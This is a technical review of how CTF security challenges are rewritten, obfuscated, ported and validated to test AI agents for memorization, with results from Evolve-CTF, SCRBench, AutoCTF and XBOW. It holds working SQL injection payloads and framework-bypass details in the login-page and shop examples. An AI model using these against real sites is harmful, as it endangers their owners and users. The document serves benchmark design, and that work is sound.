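Honarvar and colleagues applied the tool to 16 challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode, an older collection. Three require the solver to write decryption code. In ten, the solver must work around something in a supplied script, for example by removing a password check or a line that makes the program exit early. In the remaining three, the solver runs a supplied file, sometimes with a password or another input.

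The nine models tested were released between June and December 2025 and included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. Four also ran with reasoning set to high, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to 1,040 attempts for each of the 24 kinds of version, or 24,960 in all.

The three run-the-file challenges were trivial in every version, and they raise all the averages. The last column below gives the estimated solve rate on the other 13, assuming that agents always solved those three.

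| Version | Solve rate, all 16 challenges | Estimate for the other 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 98% |
| Renaming (R) | 97.3% | 97% |
| Comments (T4) | 97.0% | 96% |
| Loops (T1) | 88.5% | 86% |
| Renaming and loops (R, T1) | 81.2% | 77% |
| Combined insertions (T5) | 64.0% | 56% |
| Renaming and combined insertions (R, T5) | 55.7% | 45% |
| Obfuscator (O) | 28.4% | 12% |
| Branches and obfuscator (T2, O) | 22.9% | 5% |

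The 90% confidence interval is 96.7% to 99.3% for the originals, 95.8% to 98.9% for the renamed versions and 95.1% to 98.9% for those with added comments. These intervals overlap almost completely, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that renaming or comments alone made a difference. The drop with combined insertions is much too large to be chance. The intervals for both T5 versions without the obfuscator are entirely below those of every version that used neither T5 nor the obfuscator.

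Mixing the insertions lowered the solve rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Loops alone lowered it by 9.5 points, comments by 1.0, and branches and functions by at most 8.6 each, which adds up to no more than 28 points. T5, which mixed them, lowered it by 34 points, even though it used fewer insertions of each kind.

Renaming also had a larger effect in cluttered code. Alone, it lowered performance by 0.7 points, but adding it to inserted loops lowered performance by another 7.3 points, and adding it to combined insertions by another 8.3. This may be because meaningful names help an agent pick out the original code among the junk, though Honarvar and colleagues did not test this directly. The small effect of renaming in a clean program is therefore a poor predictor of its effect in combination with other changes.

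Evolve-CTF inserts code around the original code but does not convert its loops, reorder its statements or split its functions. Honarvar and colleagues suggest control-flow changes as a possible extension, so their results provide little evidence about restructuring.

The SCRBench experiment included some restructuring, though its task was much simpler than solving a challenge. Models compared two short programs and judged whether they would always give the same output. The programs differed by one to five changes. The harmless ones included converting a loop, swapping the two sides of a comparison and adding a branch that never runs. Half of the pairs also contained another kind of change that altered the behaviour, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

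Saghatchian and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, fell from 78.56% with one change to 60.67% with five, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, stayed above 99% throughout when prompted to reason step by step. Some models can therefore handle several small changes at once, at least when the programs are short.

### How agents dealt with the added code

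Agents needed many more tool calls for the combined insertions (T5). Across all attempts, they made 4,440 calls on the originals, 4,535 on the renamed versions and 8,776 on the T5 versions. The average rose from about four calls per attempt on the originals to more than eight on T5.

The mix of commands also changed. Agents made 1,786 calls to `grep`, which searches text for a pattern, on T5 versions, but `grep` was not among the ten most-used tools on the originals. Calls to `sed`, which can print selected lines of a file, rose from 124 to 943. Calls to `cat`, which prints a whole file, hardly changed, so the agents were searching for the relevant lines as well as reading the files.

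DeepSeek V3.2 did this well on a Cybench challenge called Primary Knowledge, after both renaming and combined insertions. The challenge uses RSA, an encryption method whose public key normally includes the product of two secret prime numbers. This program uses only one prime, which makes the message easy to decrypt. The agent first searched for the line that imports the flag. It then noticed a call to `pow` with three arguments, which is typical of RSA, and searched for `bytes_to_long`, a library function that turns text into a number. That search found the line that prepares the flag for encryption, and the agent printed the ten or so lines around it.

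The search worked because renaming does not change built-in and library names such as `pow` and `bytes_to_long`. Web applications contain similar names, so an agent could search the login page's code for `execute` or `request.form` and find the vulnerable query no matter how much junk code surrounded it.

The obfuscator removes those landmarks by compressing the whole file. Successful agents usually recognized the compression and wrote a short script to undo it. In one attempt at Primary Knowledge, DeepSeek decompressed the file this way, decoded part of what it found and used the program's known output to solve the challenge. In another, its first decompression script failed because of a typing error. DeepSeek then tried to run the challenge file, used tokens trying to install a missing library, and eventually decompressed the code by another method. It was still making progress when it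 hit the token limit.

In Honarvar and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 made nearly twice as many tool calls per attempt on obfuscated challenges as on the originals. The average rose from 3.2 to 6.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 4.7 to 9.1 for GPT-5.1. Honarvar and colleagues nevertheless report no marked increase in tool use for obfuscated challenges.

Once the obfuscator had run, other changes made little difference. The solve rates for all 12 obfuscated versions lay between 22.9% and 28.8%, and many of their intervals overlapped. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) reports a similar threshold for finding internet addresses in source code. Most models found the addresses every time despite renaming, dead code and altered structure, but failed completely once the addresses were encrypted, even though the key was in the code.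 Adding dead code to the encrypted versions made the results little worse.

### Reasoning effort and the token limit

Setting reasoning to high had little effect. Honarvar and colleagues scored each configuration by its estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen rival on the same version of a challenge, counting ties as half. High reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 46.4% to 52.4% and left Kimi K2's almost unchanged. Qwen 3 Max's score fell from 48.9% to 47.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60.4% to 56.1%. GPT-5.1's gain was most noticeable on one InterCode challenge that requires converting a number to binary.

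Step-by-step reasoning mattered far more in SCRBench. Without a prompt to reason, Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 98.33% with one change to 79.33% with five. The difference may arise because agents already write out explanations between tool calls, and DeepSeek also put long passages of reasoning in its script comments. An extra allowance for reasoning would then help agents less than it helps a model that otherwise answers immediately.

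In the Evolve-CTF experiment, agents almost always failed because they ran out of tokens before they had an answer, and seldom because they were confident of a wrong one. The token limit accounted for 97.9% of failures, submitting three wrong flags for 1.1%, and InterCode's limit of 50 messages for the remaining 1%.

The solve rates therefore depend on the token budget as well as the models. A cluttered file uses more tokens whenever an agent prints it, and agent systems commonly send earlier output back to the model at each step. If the limit counts that repeated text, printing one long file early could use up much of the budget. Honarvar and colleagues expect that a larger budget would turn some failed attempts into solves but would not change their finding that these rewrites require much more effort. That seems right, given the tool calls. But the 64.0% solve rate was measured with a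 budget of 200,000 tokens, and nobody has shown how much of the gap would remain with a million.

### Limits of the challenge set

The researchers chose challenges that models could already solve. Success rates therefore had plenty of room to fall, but the results don't show what happens on challenges at the edge of what an agent can do, where any additional effort might matter more. The challenges are also less varied than one might expect from a set of 16. Besides the three that only require running a file, five InterCode challenges can all be solved the same way, by working out a password from a check in the code or deleting the check.

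That second option shows how much the set differs from web security tasks. The solver has the script, so it can edit the check and run the result. On the login page, the flag is on a server that the agent cannot edit, so the agent has to send a request that exploits the running program. The set contains small Python scripts and no web applications, so it cannot be used to measure how inserted code affects an agent that must follow user input through routes, templates and database queries. A web application's source may also be spread over many files, and agents may already use search to navigate it. Clutter could then hinder them less than it did in these scripts, or more if it filled every file.

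The inserted code also looks artificial. Few real programs contain loops controlled by arithmetic on punctuation marks, or functions named with random strings in several alphabets. Such code severely tests whether an agent can ignore clutter, but the agent's score could fall just because there is more to read, whether or not the model had memorized the original. An evaluator who wants to change a challenge's appearance without giving the agent much extra work could add a few plausible unused functions and restructure some of the code by hand. The effect of these milder changes on agents is unknown.

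No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models released in 2026. A newer agent that searches more efficiently, or decompresses the obfuscated file on the first attempt, could score much higher within the same 200,000 tokens.

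## Changing the framework or language, or moving the vulnerability

After renaming and restructuring, the login page is still a Flask program that joins user input into an SQL query when someone logs in. An editor can change more by rewriting the program for another web framework or in another language, or by moving the flaw elsewhere. Most such changes are class-preserving rewrites, which keep the vulnerability class and the idea of the exploit but not the program's exact behaviour. Evolve-CTF makes none of these changes. Honarvar and colleagues limited the tool to Python because the language is widely used, many CTF challenges use it and models handle it well.

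### From Flask to Django

Django is a larger Python framework with its own tools for database queries, page templates and forms. A programmer who ported the login page in the usual Django style would define a class for the user table, say `Account`, and replace the whole query with one line:

```python
account = Account.objects.filter(username=username, password=password).first()
```

Django writes the SQL itself and passes the two values to the database separately, so a quotation mark in the username is just another character. Ordinary logins work as before, but the injection fails and the challenge has no solution. To keep the flaw, the port has to bypass Django's query builder:

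```python
from django.db import connection
from django.http import HttpResponse
from django.views.decorators.csrf import csrf_exempt

FLAG = open("flag.txt").read()

@csrf_exempt
def login(request):
    username = request.POST["username"]
    password = request.POST["password"]
    query = ("SELECT username FROM users WHERE username = '" + username
             + "' AND password = '" + password + "'")
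    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute(query)
        row = cursor.fetchone()
    if row:
        return HttpResponse("Welcome " + row[0] + ": " + FLAG)
    return HttpResponse("Invalid login", status=401)
```

The line `@csrf_exempt` also matters because Django, by default, rejects a form submission unless it carries a token that matches a cookie. Without the exemption, the reference solution would get an error before its input reached the query. The injection would still be there, but the agent would have to supply the token first.

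Three of Django's defaults can remove a weakness during a port:

| Default | Weakness it removes | What the port needs to keep the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The query builder passes values separately | SQL injection | A query made by joining strings, run through `cursor.execute` |
| Templates escape the values they print | Cross-site scripting | The `safe` filter on the printed value |
| Form submissions need a token | Cross-site request forgery | `@csrf_exempt`, and a session cookie that browsers send from other sites |

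In cross-site scripting, an attacker submits text that contains a script, and the application sends it to other visitors' browsers, which run it. Escaping replaces characters such as `<` with codes, so the browser displays the script as text. Flask escapes values inserted into its HTML templates, but not a plain string that a function returns. Moving a page's text from such a string into a template can therefore remove the vulnerability, even if the program stays in Flask.

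In cross-site request forgery, a hostile website makes a visitor's browser submit a form to the application while the visitor is logged in. To allow this in Django, the editor has to exempt the page from the token check and change the session cookie setting that stops browsers from including the cookie in form submissions from other sites.

These bypasses may make the port easier to solve than the original. Many small Flask programs build SQL by hand, but raw queries and `csrf_exempt` are unusual in Django projects, and an agent can search for them.

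Even a careful port changes some responses. If a request omits the username, Flask returns a 400 (bad request) error, while the Django version above returns a 500 (server error). An agent that treats server errors as a sign of injection could spend time investigating the 500.

### From Python to JavaScript

The next version keeps the address, the field names and the SQLite database but uses JavaScript, with the web framework Express and the database library better-sqlite3:

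```javascript
const express = require("express");
const Database = require("better-sqlite3");
const fs = require("fs");

const app = express();
app.use(express.urlencoded({ extended: false }));
const FLAG = fs.readFileSync("flag.txt", "utf8");

app.post("/login", (req, res) => {
  const { username, password } = req.body;
  const db = new Database("users.db");
  const query = "SELECT username FROM users WHERE username = '" + username
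    + "' AND password = '" + password + "'";
  const row = db.prepare(query).get();
  if (row) return res.send("Welcome " + row.username + ": " + FLAG);
  return res.status(401).send("Invalid login");
});

app.listen(8000);
```

Almost every line differs from the Python original, but SQLite receives the same query, so `' OR 1=1 --` still works and the reference solution needs no changes.

The call to `prepare` could mislead a reader, because programmers normally use it to send a query with placeholders and supply the values afterwards, which prevents injection. Here the query already contains the input when `prepare` receives it, so the call gives no protection.

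Changing the database affects the attack itself. MySQL treats two hyphens as the start of a comment only if a space or similar character follows them. In `' OR 1=1 --`, the next character is the quotation mark that the program adds, so MySQL reports a syntax error. Adding a space to the end of the input fixes the attack. The longer attack that prints the table definition needs a larger change, because MySQL has no `sqlite_master` and stores table descriptions in `information_schema`.

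### Weaknesses that survive a change of language

SQL injection carries over easily because every common language can join strings and send the result to a database. Other vulnerability classes depend on what the language or the software that runs it allows.

| Vulnerability class | Effect of a change of language |
|---|---|
| SQL injection | Survives if the new program still joins input into the query |
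| Missing access check | Survives if the roles and rules come along |
| Path traversal | Survives, though languages differ in how they handle file paths |
| Memory errors | Common in C and C++; ordinary Python, Java and Rust code prevents most of them |
| Integer overflow | Disappears in Python, whose whole numbers have no fixed maximum |
| Unsafe deserialization | Takes different forms in Python, Java and PHP; disappears if the port reads only plain data |
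| Prototype pollution | Specific to JavaScript, where an attacker can alter an object that others inherit from |

Deserialization turns stored bytes back into objects. Python's `pickle` format lets those bytes specify a function for Python to call while loading them, so an attacker who controls the bytes can run commands. Java and PHP have a similar weakness, but there the attacker generally has to build the attack from classes already in the application. A port from Python to Java can therefore keep the vulnerability class but make the exploit much harder. JavaScript's `JSON.parse` produces only plain data, so a port that uses it lacks this weakness.

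A missing access check depends on the application's rules more than on its language. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, collected 46 access-control flaws from six applications in Java, PHP, Go and Python. They write P(q) for the decision that the intended policy makes about a request q, and P_impl(q) for the decision that the code makes. The application is vulnerable if, for at least one request q,

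P(q) = deny and P_impl(q) = allow.

This definition does not refer to any language. However, the policy is rarely documented, and access that is a flaw in one application may be legitimate in another. The solver has to infer the rules from the roles and the checks on neighbouring pages. A port that omits those roles and checks may keep the unprotected page but remove the evidence that its lack of protection is a mistake.

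An evaluator might ask a language model to do the port. *When Code Crosses Borders* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on this kind of work, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. The models translated 240 vulnerable files and 480 repaired ones, from Java and PHP into Python and Go, and from C and C++ into Rust. The prompts asked for a translation and gave no task-specific guidance. Security researchers then compared each translation with its original.

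On average, 70% of the files with SQL injection were still vulnerable after translation, as were 61% of those with cross-site scripting and 73% of those with path traversal. For memory errors the figure was about 54%, which is surprisingly high because Rust normally allows such errors only in code marked `unsafe`. The researchers judged the translations by reading them and did not run exploits, so some of these flaws may have been impossible to trigger. Some flaws may also have vanished because the translation no longer worked, as only 63.3% of all translations kept the original's function.

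The models also added flaws. They lost or weakened the repair in 43% of translations of files with a repaired SQL injection, most often because they failed to replace a safe database function with an equivalent one in the new language. A model that ports a challenge could therefore break the intended weakness, or open a second route to the flag, without any sign in ordinary use. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may translate more faithfully, especially if the prompt tells them which weakness to keep.

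*SoK* (2025), which reports experiments on security problems in AI coding tools, found a similar division between vulnerability classes. Six models translated 199 short programs among Python, JavaScript, C and other languages. SQL injection persisted whatever the target language. Translations from C into Python eliminated integer overflows, while translations into C introduced memory errors, even in a task about inserting database records. The overall figures are less reliable because the paper gives a vulnerability rate of 76.2% for the originals and 65.0% for the translations, but also says that only 56 of the 199 originals were insecure, which would be 28%.

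### How much is known about scores across languages

There is very little direct evidence on whether an agent finds the same weakness harder to exploit in another language. A controlled comparison would implement one weakness in several languages or frameworks and give every version to the same agent. Chang and colleagues and *SoK* produced matched programs of this kind to study how well models translate code, but they did not have agents attack both versions.

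Benchmarks that contain several languages cannot fill the gap, because the vulnerabilities differ from language to language. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, asked agents to reproduce 80 known web vulnerabilities from their descriptions. The best agent succeeded on 38.9% of those in PHP and 11.1% of those in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. It may have done better on PHP simply because those applications were easier to install, since installation was one of the main obstacles.

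The same problem affects vulnerability detection, where a model decides whether given code is vulnerable. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025), the best model correctly classified 81% of Go functions and 66% of Python functions. The review *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024) cites an experiment on Juliet, a large suite of artificial test programs. With the same model and prompt, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, was 79% for Java and 70% for C and C++. This is closer to a controlled test, but the two parts of Juliet are not the same programs written in different languages.

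*SoK* shows that such comparisons can be misleading. In one of its detection experiments, models did better on C than on C++, but in another, which used a different dataset, they did worse on C. *SoK* attributes the reversal to the datasets.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of changing the framework. If an agent did worse on the JavaScript login page than on the Flask one, an evaluator could not yet tell how much of the difference was due to the language.

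### Moving the flaw to another part of the application

Suppose that the application around the login page is a shop. The editor repairs the login and puts the unsafe query behind a product search:

```python
# shop.py
@app.route("/search")
def search():
    if "user" not in session:
        return "Please log in", 401
    term = request.args.get("q", "")
    return {"results": find_products(term)}

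# catalogue.py
def find_products(term):
    db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
    query = "SELECT name FROM products WHERE name LIKE '%" + term + "%'"
    return [row[0] for row in db.execute(query)]
```

The flag is now in a database table called `vouchers`, and the agent has an ordinary customer account. Searching for `' OR 1=1 --` lists every product but does not reveal the flag. The agent needs a second query that reads the other table, which SQL's `UNION` adds to the first:

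```sql
' UNION SELECT code FROM vouchers --
```

The path from the attacker's input to the flag has changed at almost every step:

| Step | Login page | Search page |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open to anyone | Requires a customer login |
| Attacker's input | Form field `username` | `q` in the web address |
| Route through the code | Joined into the query in the same function | Passed to `find_products` in another file, then joined |
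| Dangerous operation | `db.execute(query)` | `db.execute(query)` |
| Reaching the flag | Any matching row makes the page print it | The agent must find the right table and read it |
| Requests needed | One | Three: log in, read the table definitions, read the flag |

An editor can make these changes separately. Moving only the query to another file is still a strict rewrite, and it matters only to an agent that reads the source. A new endpoint changes where the agent has to look, moving the flag changes the attack string, and the login adds a precondition. If the editor makes all the changes at once, a lower solve rate does not show which one made the challenge harder.

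Moving the flaw up or down within a function probably has little effect. *SoK* tested six models on vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Java and found no systematic relation between a flaw's position and the models' chance of detecting it. This evidence is also indirect, because the flaws at different positions were in different functions.

Spreading a flaw across files can hide it from a reader who sees only one of them. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, give an example from libgit2, a version-control library. One function can report success while handing back a null pointer, which is harmless if the caller checks for it. The caller, in another file, uses the pointer without checking, so the program can crash.

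Showing a model the related functions does not always help. Lira and colleagues tested 237 functions both alone and with the functions they called. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 73.8% as vulnerable when they were shown alone, but 54.0% when the called functions were included. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged close to 98% in both conditions. However, every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. Although the experiment shows that extra code can change a model's answer, it cannot show which models understood the connection between files.

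The number of steps needed to reach a page also seems to matter. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. They planted 36 of these behind ordinary pages that an agent had to find first. In WordPress, for example, they removed the filter on file paths from a function in the administration area. An agent had to enter that area, find the function and then try a path traversal attack.

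GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities whose endpoints were two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six interactions away. The deeper vulnerabilities were different ones, so they may also have been harder for other reasons. But telling agents which addresses were vulnerable raised success rates by as much as 21.81 percentage points, which suggests that finding the page was a large part of the difficulty.

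The clearest evidence on preconditions comes from the study that compared PHP with TypeScript. Liu and colleagues gave agents the same 12 SQL injection vulnerabilities under three conditions: with a working login token, with the agent having to log in by itself, and with no information about logging in. The best combination of agent and model triggered eight, six and one of the 12 vulnerabilities, respectively (67%, 50% and 8%). All nine combinations did worse with each successive condition.

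The vulnerabilities stayed the same, so the different kinds of flaw in other benchmarks cannot explain this drop. The researchers varied the help they gave the agents and left the applications unchanged, but adding a login to a challenge would create much the same obstacle. The effect may be smaller now, because the agents used models from 2025 and had no web browser, which made logging in harder than it would be for many current agents.

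### AutoCTF: putting new bugs into the same programs

An evaluator can also start with a harmless program and add flaws automatically, rather than move an existing flaw. Hulin, Davis and colleagues did this in *AutoCTF* for a student contest in May 2017. They wanted to make challenges cheap enough for regular practice. They estimated from the contract for an earlier US government competition that a handmade challenge cost about $15,000, and organizers could rarely reuse one because solutions were published.

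Their method builds on LAVA, a system that adds memory errors to C programs. LAVA runs a program on a sample input and tracks the input's bytes through the program's variables to find ones that the program has copied largely unchanged and hardly uses in its decisions. It picks a later point in the same run, such as an assignment to an array, and inserts code there that damages memory if those bytes equal a particular four-byte value. Every bug therefore comes with an input that triggers it.

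LAVA's original bugs only crashed the program, which is not enough to steal a flag. Hulin and colleagues added two kinds that an attacker can exploit. One moves the stack pointer into data the attacker controls, and the processor then reads the address of the next code to run from that data. The other lets the attacker write chosen bytes at a chosen distance from an existing memory location. They also added a bug that prints a memory address, because the operating system places code at unpredictable addresses and an attacker needs to know where it is.

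The researchers wrote two small programs to receive the bugs. `blecho` (239 lines) stores and retrieves values, and `fifth` (364 lines) runs programs in a simple invented language. LAVA found 25,937 possible bugs for `blecho` and 10,856 for `fifth`. For each challenge, a researcher picked a bug of the right kind from these, inserted it and inspected the result.

A player with two versions of the same program could compare them and find the inserted code, so the researchers added decoy bugs that crash the program but give the attacker no useful control. Creating and inspecting a challenge took about an hour. Proving that someone could exploit it took several more hours, because LAVA supplied only an input that triggered the bug, not a working attack.

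The contest lasted a week and had eight challenges, four with bugs from LAVA and four with bugs the researchers inserted by hand. Four university teams registered and one dropped out. The other three each solved at least one challenge, and the winners solved four. At New York University, 15 to 20 students took part on the first day, but all except the two most experienced then gave up.

The researchers interviewed six players afterwards and concluded that the challenges had been too difficult. Several players noticed the four-byte comparisons, which look unnatural in a program. Most could tell that the decoys were useless, but at least one got stuck on them and found them demotivating. Hulin and colleagues suggest, based on the solves, that automatic and handmade bugs are roughly equivalent, but with so few solves the contest is weak support for that claim.

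The interviews are more informative about prior knowledge. Some players said they could build on what they had learned from earlier versions of a program, and one experienced player felt that almost all the remaining difficulty was in writing the exploit. Three of the winning team's four solves were in `fifth`, which the team had studied closely. A model that has memorized a public program could benefit in the same way after an editor moves the bug, because it can still use what it memorized about the rest of the program.

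AutoCTF could not insert path traversal or use-after-free bugs, so the researchers added those by hand. They thought LAVA could be extended to insert both, but expected flaws in an application's logic to be much harder because a tool needs a precise description of what to insert. The contest tested only people, so it provides no solve rates for models.

### XBOW: keeping only the vulnerability class

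XBOW went further and had its 104 web challenges written as new programs instead of rewriting existing ones. *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024) describes how the company commissioned the challenges from several security-testing firms. XBOW gave the firms a list of vulnerability classes, including SQL injection and missing access checks, and let them design each application.

This approach removes any particular program or exploit that a model could have memorized, as long as the suppliers did not reuse old work. But the new challenges have no originals, so an evaluator cannot calculate a paired drop, which is the score on original items minus the score on rewritten versions of the same items. Two SQL injection challenges from different suppliers may differ in framework, code length and number of steps to the flaw. An evaluator could compare average scores on many old and new challenges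 of the same class, but any difference in difficulty between the two groups would affect the result.

XBOW reported that its automated security tester solved 85% of the challenges. At the time, Waisman could argue that no model had been trained on them. The company then published all 104 in November 2024. It included a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the files, and asked developers to leave them out of training data. The string offers no protection if a developer ignores it or if somebody publishes a solution without it. Later models may have been trained on the challenges, so evaluators can no longer assume that the challenges are new to them.

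## Checking that a rewritten challenge is still vulnerable and solvable

A faulty rewrite can make agents' scores too low or too high. If the editor accidentally removes the weakness, every agent fails, and the lower score looks like evidence of memorization. If the editor opens an easier route to the flag, agents can succeed without finding the intended weakness, which may hide a real drop in performance.

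Checking should begin with the original challenge, because a solution that never worked cannot test a rewrite. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) left out some InterCode tasks as unsolvable. Honarvar and colleagues dropped challenges without a usable scripted solution and found a bug in one of the collection's own solutions.

### Six checks in order

Once the original solution works, the evaluator can put the rewritten challenge through six checks:

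| Check | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build and start the program | A variable renamed to `class`, a reserved word | A variable renamed to `request`, which breaks the page only when somebody logs in |
| 2. Run the ordinary tests | A variable renamed to `request` | A safe query that removes the injection |
| 3. Run the reference solution, translated through the rename map | A safe query that removes the injection | A lost access check that shows the flag to every visitor |
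| 4. Run the same solution on a patched copy | A lost access check that shows the flag to every visitor | A second route to the flag that the solution does not use |
| 5. Look for unintended solutions | A second route, if somebody tries it | A route that nobody thinks of |
| 6. Replace the flag and repeat the solution | The old flag left in a file | The old flag left in encoded form |

Any repair can introduce a new fault, so the evaluator should go back to the build after each one.

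A rewritten Python program can start without errors even if a rename broke it, because Python does not look up the names inside a function until the function runs. Ordinary tests can catch these errors by running the functions. Many CTF challenges have no test suite, but an evaluator can record some normal requests and responses on the original, translate both through the rename map, then replay the requests on the rewritten version and compare the responses. The recordings should include refusals, such as a login with the wrong password, as well as successes.

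The reference solution passes only if it recovers the exact flag, since a looser test might count any server error as a successful attack. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) similarly tested proof-of-concept inputs, which trigger a known flaw, with scripts that signalled failure only for a crash linked to the vulnerability. They ran each input ten times because some flaws do not appear in every run. A web exploit may change the database, so each run needs a fresh copy of the application.

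To make the patched copy, the evaluator applies the standard repair to the rewritten program and changes nothing else. If the solution still gets the flag, the flag does not depend on the intended weakness. If the solution fails, the repair may have removed the weakness or broken the whole page, so the patched copy must also pass the ordinary tests. Le and colleagues validated the 112 bugs in their dataset similarly. With the developers' own patch in place, each program had to build, survive the triggering input and pass its tests. The researchers repaired or discarded the cases that did not.

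An evaluator can't be sure of finding every unintended solution, but the obvious places to look are the lines that the editor changed and any files that the agent can read. Le and colleagues warn that a repository's Git history can contain the later fix, and that loose file permissions can expose the benchmark's information about it. An evaluator can also let an agent attack the patched copy, where any flag it recovers came from memory or by some route other than the patched vulnerability.

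Replacing the flag can take more than editing one file. In Dynastic, a Cybench challenge that Honarvar and colleagues used, the solver receives an encryption script and an encrypted message containing the flag, so the evaluator has to encrypt the new flag with the same script. In one InterCode challenge, the solver works out part of the flag from a check in the source, so that check has to change too. The evaluator also has to put the new flag in the scoring program, then run the reference solution a last time to confirm that the flag it recovers matches the one in the scoring program.

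### A faulty rewrite of the login page

Suppose an editor starts from the renamed login page, with its `handle` and `passphrase` fields, and disguises it further by replacing the equals signs in the query with `LIKE`, SQL's operator for matching patterns:

```python
stmt = ("SELECT handle FROM members WHERE handle LIKE '" + handle
        + "' AND passphrase LIKE '" + passphrase + "'")
```

The editor also rebuilds the database but forgets one column, which is still called `password`.

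The program starts normally because it does not open the database until somebody logs in. The ordinary tests catch the forgotten column because a login with the correct password produces a server error. The query uses a `passphrase` column that does not exist.

The reference solution would not have exposed this fault. Its input, `' OR 1=1 --`, comments out the rest of the query, which contains the only mention of the missing column. The attack therefore succeeds even though every ordinary login fails. An evaluator who tested only the exploit would have approved the page, and an agent that began with a normal login would have seen an error that the original page never produced.

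The editor renames the column and starts the checks again. Correct logins now succeed, wrong ones get "Access denied", and the reference solution returns the flag. The patched copy passes the values separately:

```python
stmt = "SELECT handle FROM members WHERE handle LIKE ? AND passphrase LIKE ?"
found = store.execute(stmt, (handle, passphrase)).fetchone()
```

Here the attack string is just a pattern that matches no account, so the page rejects it. The rewrite is still faulty even though it has passed the first four checks.

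In a `LIKE` pattern, the percent sign matches any run of characters. A solver who enters `%` as both the handle and the passphrase matches the `admin` row and receives the flag without injecting anything. This also works on the patched copy, but the reference solution does not use it. Someone looking for unintended solutions has a good chance of finding it by asking what `LIKE` accepts that an equals sign does not. The editor restores the equals signs and repeats the earlier checks before replacing the flag.

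### Labels that no longer match the code

Scoring a CTF challenge requires only a flag, but benchmarks for vulnerability detection also need labels that record where the weakness is. A rewrite can make these labels wrong even when the program behaves exactly as before.

In the original login page, the unsafe query is in the function `login`, on lines 12 and 13. If an editor inserts three comment lines above the function, the query moves to lines 15 and 16, and lines 12 and 13 now hold the code that reads the form fields. With the old labels, a model that finds the query gets no credit, while a model that recites the line numbers from memory gets full marks. Renaming `login` causes a similar error, because the label then refers to a function that no longer exists. Outdated labels can therefore cause a drop in score that has nothing to do with memorization.

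*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) describes a benchmark with tools for keeping labels correct through a series of rewrites. The benchmark, RustMizan, covers 42 publicly recorded memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust programs. Each program comes in up to three sizes (the whole package, the relevant file and the relevant function), in vulnerable and, where a fix existed, patched form. All 173 resulting versions compile. The labels give the type of weakness and the functions and lines that contain it.

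The framework saves a backup before each change. It then checks that the program compiles and the labels still fit, and restores the backup if any step fails. At the start, it removes all the original comments, since some name the vulnerability that a patch fixed.

The framework updates the labels in three ways, depending on the kind of change:

- When it reformats or inserts code, it first puts a unique comment above each vulnerable line. The comment moves with the line. The framework then reads the new line number and deletes the comment.
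- When it restructures code through a syntax tree, such marker comments would disappear, because the Rust parsing library discards comments. The framework instead searches for the exact text of each vulnerable line before and after the change.
- When it renames something, the text of a vulnerable line may legitimately change. The framework keeps a rename map, updates the labels from it and confirms that a line still exists at the expected place.

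Text matching cannot identify the vulnerable line if an identical line appears elsewhere in the file. The framework then leaves that file unchanged and rewrites only the others, as happened in 29 of the 173 versions. This protects the labels, but a model may still recognize the unchanged file, which contains the vulnerability. Some changes also work only on files that contain particular code, such as a loop. The framework logs whether it applied, partly applied or skipped each change. An evaluator should read that log before treating every version as equally well disguised.

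Labels can also be wrong from the start. The researchers treat a program as safe once its developers have patched it. To check this, they ran two analysis tools, each on one vulnerability. Kani, which examines a program's possible executions up to a set limit, found an out-of-bounds write in the vulnerable versions but not in the patched ones. RAPx found a double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice. It still warned about the patched versions, because the flaw remains if an earlier call fails. A model that correctly reported this remaining flaw would contradict the label.

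### Rewrites made by compiler tools and by language models

RustMizan relies on Rust's standard formatter, parser and language server (the program that lets a code editor rename a function throughout a project), which implement the language's rules. According to *RUSTMIZAN*, this guarantees "compilability and semantic equivalence by construction", without people or language models checking each result. The researchers also applied every change to well-tested open-source packages and confirmed that the packages' own tests still passed.

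That guarantee depends on the rewriting rules being correct. One rule turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop and declares the loop's iterator, the object that supplies its items, before the loop. In the printed example, the iterator then exists until the end of the surrounding block, whereas a `for` loop discards it as soon as the loop ends. For most iterators this makes no difference, but some run clean-up code when Rust discards them. That code would run later, which could matter in a benchmark about memory errors. The tool may add a surrounding block that the example leaves out, but a correct parser doesn't show whether it does.

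*CodeMorph* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for the rewriting instead. It disguises code used to test code completion in C/C++, Go, Java, Python and Rust. A version of GPT-4 applies one of 26 kinds of change, and the system compiles the result or checks its syntax. At least two of three other models must then judge that the behaviour is the same. After the initial changes, the system repeats these steps for up to 15 rounds, keeping changes that do not make the code more similar to the original.

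The researchers then read every finished program. Four of the 20 Java programs no longer behaved like the original, and each of the other languages had between zero and three faulty programs. One Java program in five was therefore wrong after passing the automatic checks, though Rao and colleagues call this high accuracy. Once a person noticed a problem, a second attempt usually fixed it.

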